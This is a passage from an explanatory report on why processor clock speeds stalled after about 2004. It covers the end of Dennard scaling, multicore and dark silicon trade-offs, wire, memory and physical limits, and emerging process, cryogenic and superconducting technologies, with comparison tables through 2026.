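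Clock speed also rose much faster than the ideal rule allows, which made the heat problem worse. *CPU DB* compares the 80386 with a Pentium 4. Feature size fell 16-fold, so 256 times as many transistors could fit in the same area. Each had a sixteenth of the capacitance, so capacitance per unit area rose 16-fold. Voltage fell by a factor of about four, and frequency rose 200-fold. The formula for dynamic power gives 16 × 200 / 4², a 200-fold increase in power per unit area.

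The actual increase was about 32-fold by 2005. Designers avoided the rest with measures such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal in idle parts of the chip. These savings had stopped growing by the time of the study.

If clock speed had risen only with the 16-fold shrink, the same calculation would give a 16-fold increase (16 × 16 / 4²) even without those measures. So voltages falling too slowly and clock speeds rising too quickly both contributed to the heat. After about 2000, designers returned to shorter pipelines that do more work in each stage. Logic gates kept getting faster, but for some years this only offset the extra work per stage, so clock speeds barely changed.

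### The end of the Pentium 4 line

Intel's Pentium 4 was the clearest example of a chip designed for clock speed. In February 2004 Intel began shipping a new version, code-named Prescott, with features of 90 nanometers instead of 130. Its successor, Tejas, was due in 2005.

On May 7, 2004, Intel canceled Tejas and Jayhawk, a related server chip (Burt, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*, 2004). It would instead speed up work on dual-core chips. The change brought those chips forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*.

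Intel denied that it had cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk because of engineering problems. A spokesman told IT World Canada that the company could have dual-core chips ready soon enough for the change to make business sense. The same article mentions reports that the two cancelled chips used even more power than Prescott, and says Intel planned to base later chips on the Pentium M, a laptop processor that used much less power. Less than two weeks after the cancellation, The New York Times reported that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, told the newspaper that "classical scaling is dead".

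Later in 2004, Intel also dropped plans for a faster version of the existing Pentium 4. Gruener notes in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that this left the company's top speed at 3.8 gigahertz, about 750 times the 5 megahertz of its 8088 processor from 1979.

Two slower cores were attractive because a lower clock speed allows a lower voltage. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a processor at half its maximum frequency needs only 65% of its maximum voltage. Its dynamic power is then 0.5 × 0.65², or 21% of the maximum. Two such cores use 42% of the dynamic power of one fast core and can do the same work per second if the work divides evenly. But doubling the hardware also increases leakage, which offsets part of the saving.

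Simpler cores save power as well. The National Research Council cites a comparison of the Pentium 4 with Intel's i486 from 1989, adjusted as if both used the same transistors. The Pentium 4 was about six times as fast but used 23 times the power. For the same power, a chip could run 23 cores like the i486, which together could do almost four times as much work per second as the Pentium 4. By the break-even formula given earlier, they would finish a single job sooner than the Pentium 4 only if less than about 13% of it was serial. These estimates leave out the time and power the cores would spend on communication.

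### What engineers expected

Specialists had predicted the problem. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* describes a 1995 paper in which Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling. They also discussed tunneling through the gate's insulator, and expected both problems to stay manageable until 2004.

Forecasts of clock speed took longer to adjust. The 2006 edition of the industry's technology roadmap still predicted 20 gigahertz by 2012. An analysis in Gropp's *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling* concludes that the roadmap was right about how fast transistors could switch but did not account for power limits. This supports the view that heat, not transistor switching speed, stopped clock speeds from rising.

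Dennard, Cai and Kumar made a more modest projection in the same year. They calculated that by lowering the voltage slightly, engineers moving from the 65-nanometer to the 32-nanometer generation could fit four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32% faster, without using more power. They assumed that manufacturers could make transistors uniform enough to work well at lower voltages. Under the ideal rule, the number of processors would also have quadrupled, but each would have been twice as fast.

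## Clock speeds and transistor counts since 2005

The largest server processor of 2026 has about 1,600 times as many transistors as the Pentium 4 that Intel sold in 2004. The highest clock speed available rose by only about 60% over roughly the same period. Single-thread performance improved more than clock speed because cores now do more work per cycle, but its growth has also slowed.

### The record from 1971 to 2026

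A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the housing that connects one or more dies to the rest of the computer. Until the 2000s a processor was nearly always one die. Manufacturers now often join several in one package, so the transistor count of a "chip" may refer to one die or to the whole package. The table gives the transistor count for the whole package and the highest clock speed that one core can reach. For the three GPUs at the end, the last column counts streaming multiprocessors, the GPU blocks most similar to CPU cores.

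| Year | Chip | Transistors in package | Dies | Top clock speed | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 1 | 740 kHz | 1 |
| 1985 | Intel 80386 | 275,000 | 1 | 16 MHz | 1 |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 1 | 66 MHz | 1 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 1 | 1.5 GHz | 1 |
| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 (Prescott) | 125 million | 1 | 3.8 GHz | 1 |
| 2006 | Intel Core 2 Extreme | 291 million | 1 | 2.9 GHz | 2 |
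| 2017 | AMD Epyc 7601 | 19 billion | 4 | 3.2 GHz | 32 |
| 2024 | AMD Ryzen 9 9950X (desktop) | About 20 billion | 3 | 5.7 GHz | 16 |
| 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS (desktop) | Not published | 1 | 6.2 GHz | 24 |
| 2026 | AMD Epyc 9996 (Venice) | 203 billion | 10 | 4.1 GHz | 256 |
| 2016 | Nvidia P100 (GPU) | 15 billion | 1 | 1.5 GHz | 56 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 (GPU) | 80 billion | 1 | About 2 GHz | 132 |
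| 2024 | Nvidia B200 (GPU) | 208 billion | 2 | About 2 GHz | 148 |

Sources differ slightly even on the oldest chip: WikiChip's *4004* counts 2,250 transistors instead of the usual 2,300.

AMD announced Venice, its sixth generation of Epyc server processors, in July 2026. AMD's specifications give the 256-core model a top speed of 4.1 gigahertz and a base speed of 2.55 gigahertz, which the chip should sustain with all its cores busy. Headlines combined Venice's 256 cores and 203 billion transistors with a 5-gigahertz clock, but only versions with 96 cores or fewer reach that speed, according to the list in Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*.

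The transistor count comes from *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (Mujtaba, 2026) and covers ten dies, eight with cores and two that handle input and output. They average about 20 billion transistors each, a quarter of the number on the H100's single die. Designers split chips into several dies partly because a die cannot be larger than the area a chipmaking machine exposes at once. The semiconductor industry's shared technology roadmap put that area at 858 square millimeters (ITRS, *Executive Summary*, 2007). The H100's die nearly fills it at 814 square millimeters, and the B200 gets past the limit by using two dies.

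### Growth before and after 2005

The table below compares average annual growth before and after the break. The clock speeds are those of desktop chips after the 4004, and the single-thread figures cover slightly different years.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top clock speed | 30% (1971–2004) | 2.5% (2004–2024) |
| Transistors per package | 39% (1971–2004) | 40% (2004–2026) |
| Transistors per square millimeter | 30% (1971–2004) | 28% (2004–2022) |
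| Single-thread performance | 52% (1986–2003) | 16% (2003–2018) |

Transistor counts grew at almost the same rate before and after the break. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) gives a similar average of 41% a year for 1970 to 2010. But part of the recent growth comes from larger dies. The Pentium 4's die covered about 112 square millimeters, a seventh of the H100's, so transistor density grew more slowly than the total count. Comparing a CPU with a GPU also probably overstates growth in the later period, because GPUs have a larger share of tightly packed circuits.

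The textbook *Computer Architecture*, by John Hennessy and David Patterson, reports that annual growth in single-thread performance fell from 52% to 23% in 2003–2011, 12% in 2011–2015 and 3.5% in 2015–2018. At these lower rates, performance rose about ninefold over the 15 years. At 52% a year, it would have risen more than 500-fold.

Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 3.2 to 5 gigahertz in those 15 years, which accounts for a factor of only 1.6. Larger caches (small, fast memories near the cores), better prediction and more instructions per cycle account for some of the rest. However, Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* attributes the gains in the usual test mainly to compilers, the programs that translate code into a processor's instructions. Some compilers automatically divide a program's loops among several cores. A test that allows this no longer measures one core, so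 the ninefold increase probably overstates the gain in serial speed.

Growth since 2018 may have picked up again. XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* estimates from AMD's early figures that Venice could do 20% more work per cycle than the 2024 generation. With the top speed still at 5 gigahertz, that would be nearly 10% a year. The gain looks smaller when every core is busy. In a test that runs many copies of a program at once, AMD expects two 256-core chips to score 4,900, compared with 3,240 for two older 192-core chips. Most of this increase comes from having a third more cores, and the remaining 13% per core is no more than the increase in base clock speed.

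### Plateau or slow growth

Clock speeds largely plateaued in the first years after 2004. Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reported that processor speed had stalled for the first time in 35 years. Intel's new designs ran at lower clock speeds than the Pentium 4, and its desktop chips did not exceed 3.8 gigahertz until about 2010. After that, the top speed rose slowly.

The increase in clock speed also depends on how long a chip has to sustain it. The Pentium 4 could run at 3.8 gigahertz continuously. The Ryzen 9 9950X, released 20 years later, reaches 5.7 gigahertz in bursts, but its base speed is 4.3 gigahertz, 13% above the Pentium 4's. However, it has 16 cores to keep cool instead of one. IBM's mainframe processors, which run at a constant speed, reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 and were still at 5.5 in 2025.

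In December 2026, TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reported a rumor that AMD's next desktop chips will exceed 6 gigahertz. The rumor rests on one short post, and another developer disputes it. Intel already sells desktop chips that reach 6 gigahertz or more, so that speed would be new for AMD but not necessarily a record. Intel's next flagship is rumored to run at 5.5 gigahertz.

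### Overclocking records

Overclockers run processors faster than the manufacturer intends, usually for sport. They can cool a chip with liquid nitrogen or helium and need it to work for only a moment, so their records give some idea of how much faster a chip can run than ordinary cooling allows.

In January 2007 an Italian team ran a Pentium 4 at 8.0 gigahertz. An AMD FX-8370 reached 8.7 gigahertz in 2014, and Intel reports that a team from ASUS used liquid helium to run a Core i9-13900K at 9.008 gigahertz. The record in May 2026 was 9.206 gigahertz, on one core of a Core i9-14900KF. Heise's *Record clock speed* reports that a Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx used liquid helium to beat the previous record, 9.118 gigahertz, by less than 1%. Overclockers may test hundreds of processors to find one good enough for such an attempt.

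The record therefore rose by 15% in 19 years, or about 0.7% a year, even with extreme cooling. Removing heat faster would evidently not be enough to bring back the growth of the 1990s. This comparison understates how much transistors improved, because the Pentium 4's long pipeline made high clock speeds easier to reach than they are for a modern core.

### What the roadmap predicted

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which gave the 858-square-millimeter limit, also set targets for clock speed. In its 2001 edition, which Kahng (2002) reproduces, the target for processors in 2016 was 28.8 gigahertz. In the 2005 edition, clock speed was to rise by about 17% a year, as fast as transistor speed.

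The 2007 edition kept 17% as the target for transistors but cut the growth in clock speed to 8%, so that a chip would stay within an affordable 200 watts. It also lowered the starting point to 4.7 gigahertz. The last column below gives the fastest processor that any company had shipped by that year:

| Year | 2001 roadmap | 2007 roadmap, at 8% a year | Fastest shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz (IBM POWER6) |
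| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz | 5.2 GHz (IBM z196) |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 7.5 GHz | 5.5 GHz (IBM zEC12) |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.4 GHz | 5.5 GHz (IBM zEC12) |
| 2022 | None | 14.9 GHz | 5.8 GHz (Intel Core i9-13900K) |

The roadmap's 2007 edition started from a realistic clock speed, but its projection for 2022 was too high by a factor of more than two and a half. The fastest shipped clock speed grew by only about 1.6% a year from 2007 to 2024. The 2011 edition cut the expected growth again, to about 4% a year. The roadmap described its numbers as targets for engineers, some with no known way to meet them, so they were not purely predictions.

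The same roadmap was far more accurate about transistor density. In 2007, ITRS projected that high-performance processors would have 114 million transistors per square millimeter in 2022. The H100, released that year, has about 98 million. Engineers came close to the planned density but reached well under half the planned clock speed.

### Where the transistors went

*Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005) described Intel and AMD using their spare transistors to put two processors on one die. Companies that made chips for phones and appliances had been doing this for years, because they did not have the hundreds of engineers needed to hand-tune circuits for multi-gigahertz speeds.

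The alternative was to make one core bigger. Fred Pollack, an engineer at Intel, observed in the 1990s that a core's performance rises only with about the square root of its size if the manufacturing technology stays the same. This is known as Pollack's rule. The comparison of the i486 and the Pentium 4 in the previous section fits it well. The first Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors, 35 times as many as the i486's 1.2 million. The square root of 35 is 5.9, and the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast after adjusting for manufacturing technology.

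Suppose designers have enough transistors for n small cores. If they build one big core instead, it is √n times as fast as a small one. It finishes a job in 1/√n units of time, while the small cores need s + (1 − s)/n, where s is the serial fraction. Setting the two equal gives:

s = 1 / (√n + 1)

With four times the transistors, the small cores finish sooner than one large core if less than a third of the job is serial. With 16 times, the limit is 20%, and with 100 times it is 9%. The more transistors there are, the more parallel a job has to be for small cores alone to be faster. Designers therefore combine large and small cores. For example, Intel's Core i9-14900KS has eight large cores for serial work and 16 small ones.

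The 2007 roadmap assumed that the number of cores and the number of transistors per core would grow at the same rate, each doubling every other generation. Desktop chips have stayed close to that. The Ryzen 9 9950X has 160 times as many transistors as the 2004 Pentium 4, with 16 times as many cores and ten times as many transistors per core. The 256-core Venice chip is designed much more for parallel work, with 256 times as many cores as the Pentium 4 but only about six times as many transistors per core.

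Many of those extra transistors are in caches. Venice's largest cache holds 1,024 megabytes, or about 8.6 billion bits. At the usual six transistors per bit, it uses about 52 billion transistors, a quarter of the total. Caches also speed up serial work, because a core waits less often for main memory.

Other transistors go to circuits that do one kind of job, such as encrypting data, processing video or multiplying tables of numbers. Such multiplication makes up most of the work of neural networks. The P100 had no dedicated circuits for it, but Nvidia has since added them. Between the P100 and the B200, the number of transistors rose about 14-fold, the number of streaming multiprocessors 2.6-fold and the clock speed by only about a third.

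### Why slower cores save energy

A core with a slower clock can use a lower voltage, so its power use falls faster than its speed. Intel called this trade-off a "fundamental theorem of multicore processors" (Ross, 2008, *Why CPU Frequency Stalled*).

Dynamic power is proportional to frequency times voltage squared, so a core running at 80% of its normal frequency and voltage uses 0.8 × 0.8², or 51%, of its normal power. Two such cores therefore use about as much power as one at full speed, and they do 1.6 times as much work per second if the job divides evenly. If a fraction s of the job is serial and one full-speed core finishes the job in one unit of time, the two slower cores take (s + (1 − s)/2)/0.8 units, which simplifies to (1 + s)/1.6. They finish sooner than the single core whenever s is below 60%, which by this measure makes them a good choice for many jobs.

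The case for using slower cores in parallel weakens as engineers add more of them, because voltage cannot keep falling in proportion to frequency. If it could, eight cores at half speed would use the same power as one at full speed and do four times the work, though they would finish a job sooner only if less than 43% of it was serial. In the earlier example from Kim and colleagues, a half-speed core still uses 21% of full power, so the same power runs fewer than five of them, which together do about 2.4 times the work. Once the voltage stops falling altogether, halving the speed only halves the power, so adding cores no longer saves switching energy.

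Venice shows the trade-off in chips of a single generation. The last column below multiplies the number of cores by the base speed and divides by the power, using the figures in Tom's Hardware's list:

| Model | Cores | Base speed | Power | Core-gigahertz per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 9176F | 16 | 3.9 GHz | 200 W | 0.31 |
| Epyc 9586F | 64 | 3.75 GHz | 500 W | 0.48 |
| Epyc 9686F | 96 | 3.4 GHz | 500 W | 0.65 |
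| Epyc 9996 | 256 | 2.55 GHz | 600 W | 1.09 |

Clock speed accounts for only part of the difference. The 256-core model also uses a more compact version of the core, and the smaller models spread the power for memory and input/output over fewer cores. Even so, 256 slow cores deliver more than twice as much throughput per watt as 64 fast ones.

The 64-core model can still finish a single job first, because it can run at 5 gigahertz when only one core is working, compared with 4.1 for the 256-core model. If both drop to their base speeds for the parallel part and do the same work per cycle, the 256-core model finishes sooner only if less than about 6% of the work is serial.

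### Dark silicon

Since the end of Dennard scaling, a chip can have more transistors than it can run at once within its power limit. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon". In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues forecast that 21% of a fixed-size chip would have to be off at the 22-nanometer generation and more than half at 8 nanometers. They expected parallel programs to run only 7.9 times as fast by 2024, compared with 32 times if speed doubled in each of five generations.

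Designers of server chips have mostly slowed the cores instead of switching parts of the chip off. Venice can keep all 256 cores running, but at 2.55 gigahertz instead of 4.1. Designers have also allowed much more power than the forecast's assumed limit of about 125 watts. The 256-core chip uses 600 watts, spread over far more silicon.

In 2009 Intel's Core i7-975 had four cores at 3.33 gigahertz and used up to 130 watts. AMD's largest server chip of 2024 has 192 cores with a base speed of 2.25 gigahertz and uses 500 watts, according to Supermicro's *CPU Information*. As a rough comparison, the AMD chip's cores complete 32 times as many cycles per second in total, or about eight times as many per watt. Each cycle also does more work than in 2009, so the forecast was too pessimistic for jobs that divide evenly. It was more accurate for programs with a substantial serial part, which cannot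 keep 192 cores busy.

Dark silicon is more common among specialized circuits. A phone's video circuits sit idle while its owner reads a message, but designers accept this because the circuits use much less energy than a general-purpose core would for the same work. Such circuits can speed up their own task, including steps that have to run in order, but not the rest of the program.

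## What still limits chip speed, and what could raise it

At 5 gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A single logic gate can switch in a few picoseconds, so the clock runs far more slowly than the gates could. Several limits contribute to this gap, and today's chips are close to some of them but a factor of thousands away from others.

### Where the 200 picoseconds go

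Engineers measure how fast gates switch by connecting an odd number of inverters in a ring. Each inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so with an odd number the signal never settles. If there are five inverters and each takes 4 picoseconds, a change travels around the ring in 20 picoseconds and the pattern repeats every 40, a rate of 25 gigahertz.

A processor has to do much more in each cycle than switch a single gate. Adding two numbers takes a chain of perhaps 20 gates, most of which drive several others. At 5 gigahertz, a cycle lasts 200 picoseconds. A plausible budget is 120 picoseconds for the 20 gates, 40 for the wires between them, 20 for storing the result and 20 as a safety margin.

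The margin is there because some transistors come out slower than others, the clock signal doesn't reach every part of the chip at the same instant, and the supply voltage dips when many circuits switch at once. Intel (2026) reports that a new way of delivering power made the worst voltage dips about ten times smaller, but this allowed a clock speed only 5–6% higher.

Designers could raise the clock speed by putting fewer gates in each cycle, as they did in the Pentium 4. But at the same voltage, a chip running at 25 gigahertz would use five times the dynamic power it uses at 5 gigahertz, and a long chain of gates would finish no sooner.

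### Wires

A gate has to charge the wire at its output and the inputs of the gates at the other end. IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), a chapter of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which succeeded the ITRS, approximates the delay as:

delay = 0.69 R_d C_d + (0.69 R_d + 0.38 R_w) C_w + 0.69 (R_d + R_w) C_out

R_d is the resistance of the transistor that drives the signal, and R_w is the resistance of the wire. C_d, C_w and C_out are the capacitances of the driving gate's output, the wire and the gates at the far end. A better transistor reduces R_d but not R_w. According to IEEE, the largest term in chips beyond the 10-nanometer generation is usually R_w × C_out, so stronger transistors no longer help much unless the wires improve too.

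Long wires are worse because resistance and capacitance both grow with length, so a wire's own delay grows with the square of its length. If each micrometer of a thin wire has a resistance of 20 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads, a 100-micrometer wire has a delay of about 15 picoseconds, but a one-millimeter wire has a delay of about 1,500 picoseconds, or more than seven cycles at 5 gigahertz. Engineers reduce this delay with thicker wires, which take up more room, or with repeaters, gates that refresh the signal along the way. Splitting the one-millimeter wire into ten sections cuts its delay to about 150 picoseconds plus the delay of the repeaters, but the repeaters use power.

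Narrow wires also conduct less well than their size alone would suggest. Copper needs a lining to keep its atoms out of the insulator, and the lining takes up a growing share of the wire as the wire shrinks. In narrower wires, electrons scatter more often off the surfaces and the boundaries between crystals. At a conference in June, Intel (2026) presented ruthenium wires separated by air gaps, which had up to 35% less capacitance than the copper wires used for comparison and measurably raised frequency.

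### Memory and the speed of light

Fetching data from main memory typically takes 70 to 90 nanoseconds in tests of desktop computers. An 80-nanosecond fetch lasts 400 clock cycles at 5 gigahertz and would last 800 at 10 gigahertz.

Suppose a core completes four instructions per cycle and waits for memory once every 1,000 instructions. At 5 gigahertz, the instructions take 50 nanoseconds and the wait takes 80, for a total of 130. Doubling the clock speed reduces the total to 105, so the program runs only 24% faster.

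The speed of light accounts for very little of this 80-nanosecond delay. The memory is usually about 10 centimeters from the processor, and a signal on a circuit board, which moves at about half the speed of light, could make the round trip in 1.3 nanoseconds. The processor spends most of the time searching its caches, passing the request through its memory controller and waiting for the memory chip to detect the tiny electric charge that stores each bit. Faster kinds of memory take up more space per bit, but some AI chips keep all their weights in such memory.

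The speed of light matters more inside the processor. During one cycle at 5 gigahertz, light travels 6 centimeters in a vacuum, and a signal in a chip's insulating material could travel about 3, roughly the width of the largest dies. A core is much smaller. If a signal had to cross a 2-millimeter core and return within one cycle, the speed of light in that material would limit the clock to about 37 gigahertz. Signals in ordinary chip wires travel far more slowly than that light.

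### Heat

Nvidia's H100 uses up to 700 watts on a die of 8.14 square centimeters. That is 86 watts per square centimeter, more than ten times as much as an electric stove's hot plate. Small areas of a chip can be much hotter than the average, and Intel tests its designs at up to 1,500 watts per square centimeter.

Better cooling is possible. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease pumped water through narrow channels cut into silicon and removed 790 watts from one square centimeter, about nine times the H100's average heat output per square centimeter. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, dynamic power rises with the cube of frequency, so removing nine times as much heat allows only about twice the clock speed. Transistors also break down if the voltage is too high. These limits help explain why overclockers have gained so little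 in two decades, even with liquid helium.

### The bounds of Landauer and of Margolus and Levitin

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to Johnson (2026), a 5-nanometer silicon circuit uses 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to add two four-bit numbers. The circuit takes in eight bits and puts out five, so it has to erase about three. It uses about 900,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing three bits.

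A whole chip could use far less power before reaching the same minimum. If every one of the 203 billion transistors in AMD's Venice processor erased a bit five billion times a second, the minimum power would be about 3 watts. The real chip uses 600 watts, even though most of its transistors don't switch in a given cycle.

No practical circuit could operate at the minimum energy, because thermal noise would keep flipping its bits. Yoshikawa (2025) gives an energy barrier of about 100 kT for superconducting logic. Even if a silicon circuit needed 100 kT to erase each bit, the four-bit addition would still use more than 6,000 times as much energy as necessary. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Circuits that keep enough information to run backward could in principle use less energy, but they would have to run slowly.

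In 1998, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a limit on how fast a physical system can change state. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible level can change from one fully distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. The energy has to be present but doesn't have to turn into heat. With one electronvolt, the energy an electron gains from one volt, the limit is about 10¹⁵ changes a second. With only Landauer's minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the limit is still 17 trillion changes a second.

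| Limit | What it allows | Silicon today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer: energy to add two four-bit numbers at room temperature | 9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules | About 900,000 times |
| Margolus–Levitin: changes per second for a bit with Landauer's energy | 17 trillion | About 170 billion, at 6 picoseconds per gate | About 100 times |
| Speed of light: clock speed if a signal must cross a 2-millimeter core and return in one cycle | 37 GHz | 5 to 6 GHz | 6 to 7 times |

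Cooling a circuit lowers Landauer's minimum energy but makes the quantum limit more important. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is 75 times lower than at room temperature. A bit with only that much energy could change at most 230 billion times a second, so a circuit that cold needs more than the minimum energy to switch faster.

### New transistors and backside power

Since the early 2010s, the channel of most advanced transistors has been a thin upright fin, with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of flat ribbons and the gate surrounds each one. This gives the gate better control of the current, so the transistor leaks less and can work with a lower threshold voltage. According to Intel, processor cores with these transistors and backside power ran about 30% faster than older cores at around 0.5 volts.

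Backside power delivery moves the power wires from above the transistors to beneath them. This allows thicker power wires, which reduce voltage dips, and leaves more room for the signal wires. However, the transistors then sit between two layers of wiring, with less silicon next to them to spread the heat. Intel reports that its 18A-P process reduces the resulting temperature rise by up to 40% compared with 18A.

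The table lists the speed gains that chipmakers report for circuits using the same power. TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips for AMD, Nvidia and Apple. Its figures come from TSMC itself and from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*. The figure for Intel's 14A comes from Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies*.

| Process | Compared with | Speed gain | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
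| TSMC N5 | N7 | 15% | Fin |
| TSMC N3E | N5 | 18% | Fin |
| TSMC N2 | N3E | 10–15% | Gate-all-around |
| TSMC A16 | N2P, an improved N2 | 8–10% | Gate-all-around, backside power |
| TSMC A14 | N2 | Up to 15% | Gate-all-around |
| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | 18% | Gate-all-around, backside power |
| Intel 18A-P | Intel 18A | 9% | Gate-all-around, backside power |
| Intel 14A | Intel 18A | 15–20% | Gate-all-around, backside power |

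TSMC began producing N7 chips in 2018 and plans to start on A14 in 2028. Multiplying the speed gains for N5, N3E, N2 and A14 gives a total of 1.7 to 1.8 times over those ten years, or at most 6% a year. Clock speeds rose by about 30% a year before 2004. The new processes from Intel and TSMC are major advances mostly in power and density. Chip designers can also use a new process to lower power instead of raising speed. Intel's 18A uses 38% less power than Intel 3 at the same speed, which is more useful in a chip with hundreds of cores.

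TSMC's A16 process has slipped from 2026 to 2027, according to *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

After that, most of the growth in density will come from stacking. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Tom's Hardware) reports that imec expects the distance between neighboring transistor gates to shrink from about 48 nanometers to 42 by around 2030, then stay there until the mid-2030s. From about 2033, chipmakers may stack the two types of transistor in a CMOS logic gate. This shortens some wires, but the heat from both layers has to leave through the same area. IBM announced a stacked design called NanoStack in June 2026. *IBM creates world's first sub-1nm computer chip* (Greene, 2026) reports 50% better performance than the current generation, but this doesn't mean that a finished processor's clock would be 50% faster.

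### What the industry projects

Unlike the steep clock-speed targets of the early ITRS, the projections in its successor are nearly flat. IEEE's *Systems and Architectures* (2023), from the 2023 update of the IRDS, gives these figures:

| | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server CPU, base clock speed | 3.0–3.5 GHz | 3.4–3.7 GHz | 3.4–3.7 GHz |
| Server CPU, maximum number of cores | 128 | 384 | 640 |
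| GPU, base clock speed | 1.4 GHz | 1.6 GHz | 1.6 GHz |
| Phone processor, top clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 3.4 GHz | 3.4 GHz |

IEEE projected that server clock speeds would rise by about 9% in eight years while the number of cores grew fivefold. The industry has moved toward parallel work faster than projected. The largest version of Venice has 256 cores and uses 600 watts, which IEEE expected in 2028. Its base speed of 2.55 gigahertz is below the projected range for 2026. IEEE has since issued a 2024 edition and a 2025 update, which may revise these figures.

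Single-thread performance can rise even if clock speed stays flat. For phone processors, IEEE projects that each core will do 75% more work per cycle in 2034 than in 2022. With a 21% faster clock, each core would be about twice as fast. But this projection simply extends the trend from before 2020.

The 2020 update gave a lower forecast for clock speed. IEEE projected that it would rise from 3.1 gigahertz in 2020 to 3.5 in 2025, then fall to 2.9 in 2034 as wire resistance grew. If power per unit area had to stay constant, average clock speed would fall to 0.8 gigahertz, because stacked circuits produce more heat in the same area. The total computing done by a chip's CPU cores would then grow 3.8-fold over six generations, compared with 14-fold if engineers solved the heat problem.

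### Cryogenic silicon

Cooling a chip to 77 kelvin (−196 °C), the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, cuts the thermal voltage to about a quarter of its room-temperature value. Leakage then almost disappears, so engineers can lower the threshold and supply voltages. Electrons also move through silicon more easily. The resistance of pure copper falls about eightfold, although narrow wires gain less because electrons still scatter off their surfaces.

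Unlike the other alternatives to ordinary chips, cooled silicon already works in full-scale processors. The ETA10, a supercomputer of the late 1980s, cooled its processors with liquid nitrogen, and overclockers do the same with modern ones. Chips designed for room temperature don't get the full benefit of cooling, because their threshold voltage rises as they cool. IBM engineers reported in 2023 that gate-all-around test transistors performed about twice as well at 77 kelvin as at room temperature.

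The main obstacle to running chips at 77 kelvin is the energy used for cooling. Moving one watt of heat from that temperature to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 2.9 watts, and real coolers use around 10. To keep total power from rising, the chip would have to run on about an eleventh of its former power. At the same clock speed, that means cutting the voltage by a factor of 3.3, such as from 0.7 volts to 0.21, and a faster clock would require an even lower voltage. Small differences between transistors matter a great deal at such low voltages.

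### Superconducting logic

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. A Josephson junction is two such superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. When the current through it passes a certain level, the junction produces a voltage pulse that lasts about a picosecond. In the most common type of superconducting logic, a pulse during a clock cycle represents a 1 and no pulse represents a 0. The pulses travel along superconducting wires with almost no loss, which avoids the problem of wire resistance.

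These circuits have by far the fastest digital clocks. Johnson puts the fastest above 100 gigahertz. Inoue (2026) cites a complete processor from 2020 with 25,403 junctions that ran at 32 gigahertz and used 6.5 milliwatts, but handled only four bits at a time.

By a rough comparison, a 32-gigahertz superconducting processor takes about three times as long as a 5-gigahertz silicon one to get through a long chain of gates, although its clock is about six times as fast. Each gate in this superconducting design needs its own clock pulse, so a signal passes through only one gate per cycle, which lasts 31 picoseconds. In the silicon budget above, 20 gates share a cycle of 200 picoseconds, or 10 picoseconds each, including wires and margins. Like a very long pipeline, the superconducting processor needs many independent operations to benefit from its clock. A whole processor of this kind would have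 to run at about 100 gigahertz to match silicon's delay per gate.

*Planar Josephson junctions for sensors and electronics* (2025) sets 100 gigahertz as a near-term target and presents latency more favorably. It contrasts picosecond switching in superconducting circuits with delays of 1 to 10 nanoseconds in semiconductor components. Those delays are realistic for long thin wires and some memories, but not for silicon logic gates. According to the paper, delays also become a much bigger problem as the clock gets faster. At 200 gigahertz, a cycle lasts 5 picoseconds, and a signal traveling at half the speed of light covers only three-quarters of a millimeter in that time.

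Size is another obstacle. According to Holmes (2026), the largest superconducting logic circuit has nearly a million switching devices, or junctions, and large-scale uses would need 100 million or more. Imec reports a density of 3.8 million junctions per square centimeter, with wires 30 nanometers wide (*Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density*, Electronics For You). At that density, 100 million junctions would cover 26 square centimeters, three times the area a chipmaking machine can expose at once. The H100 has about 2,600 times as many transistors per square centimeter as imec's process has junctions.

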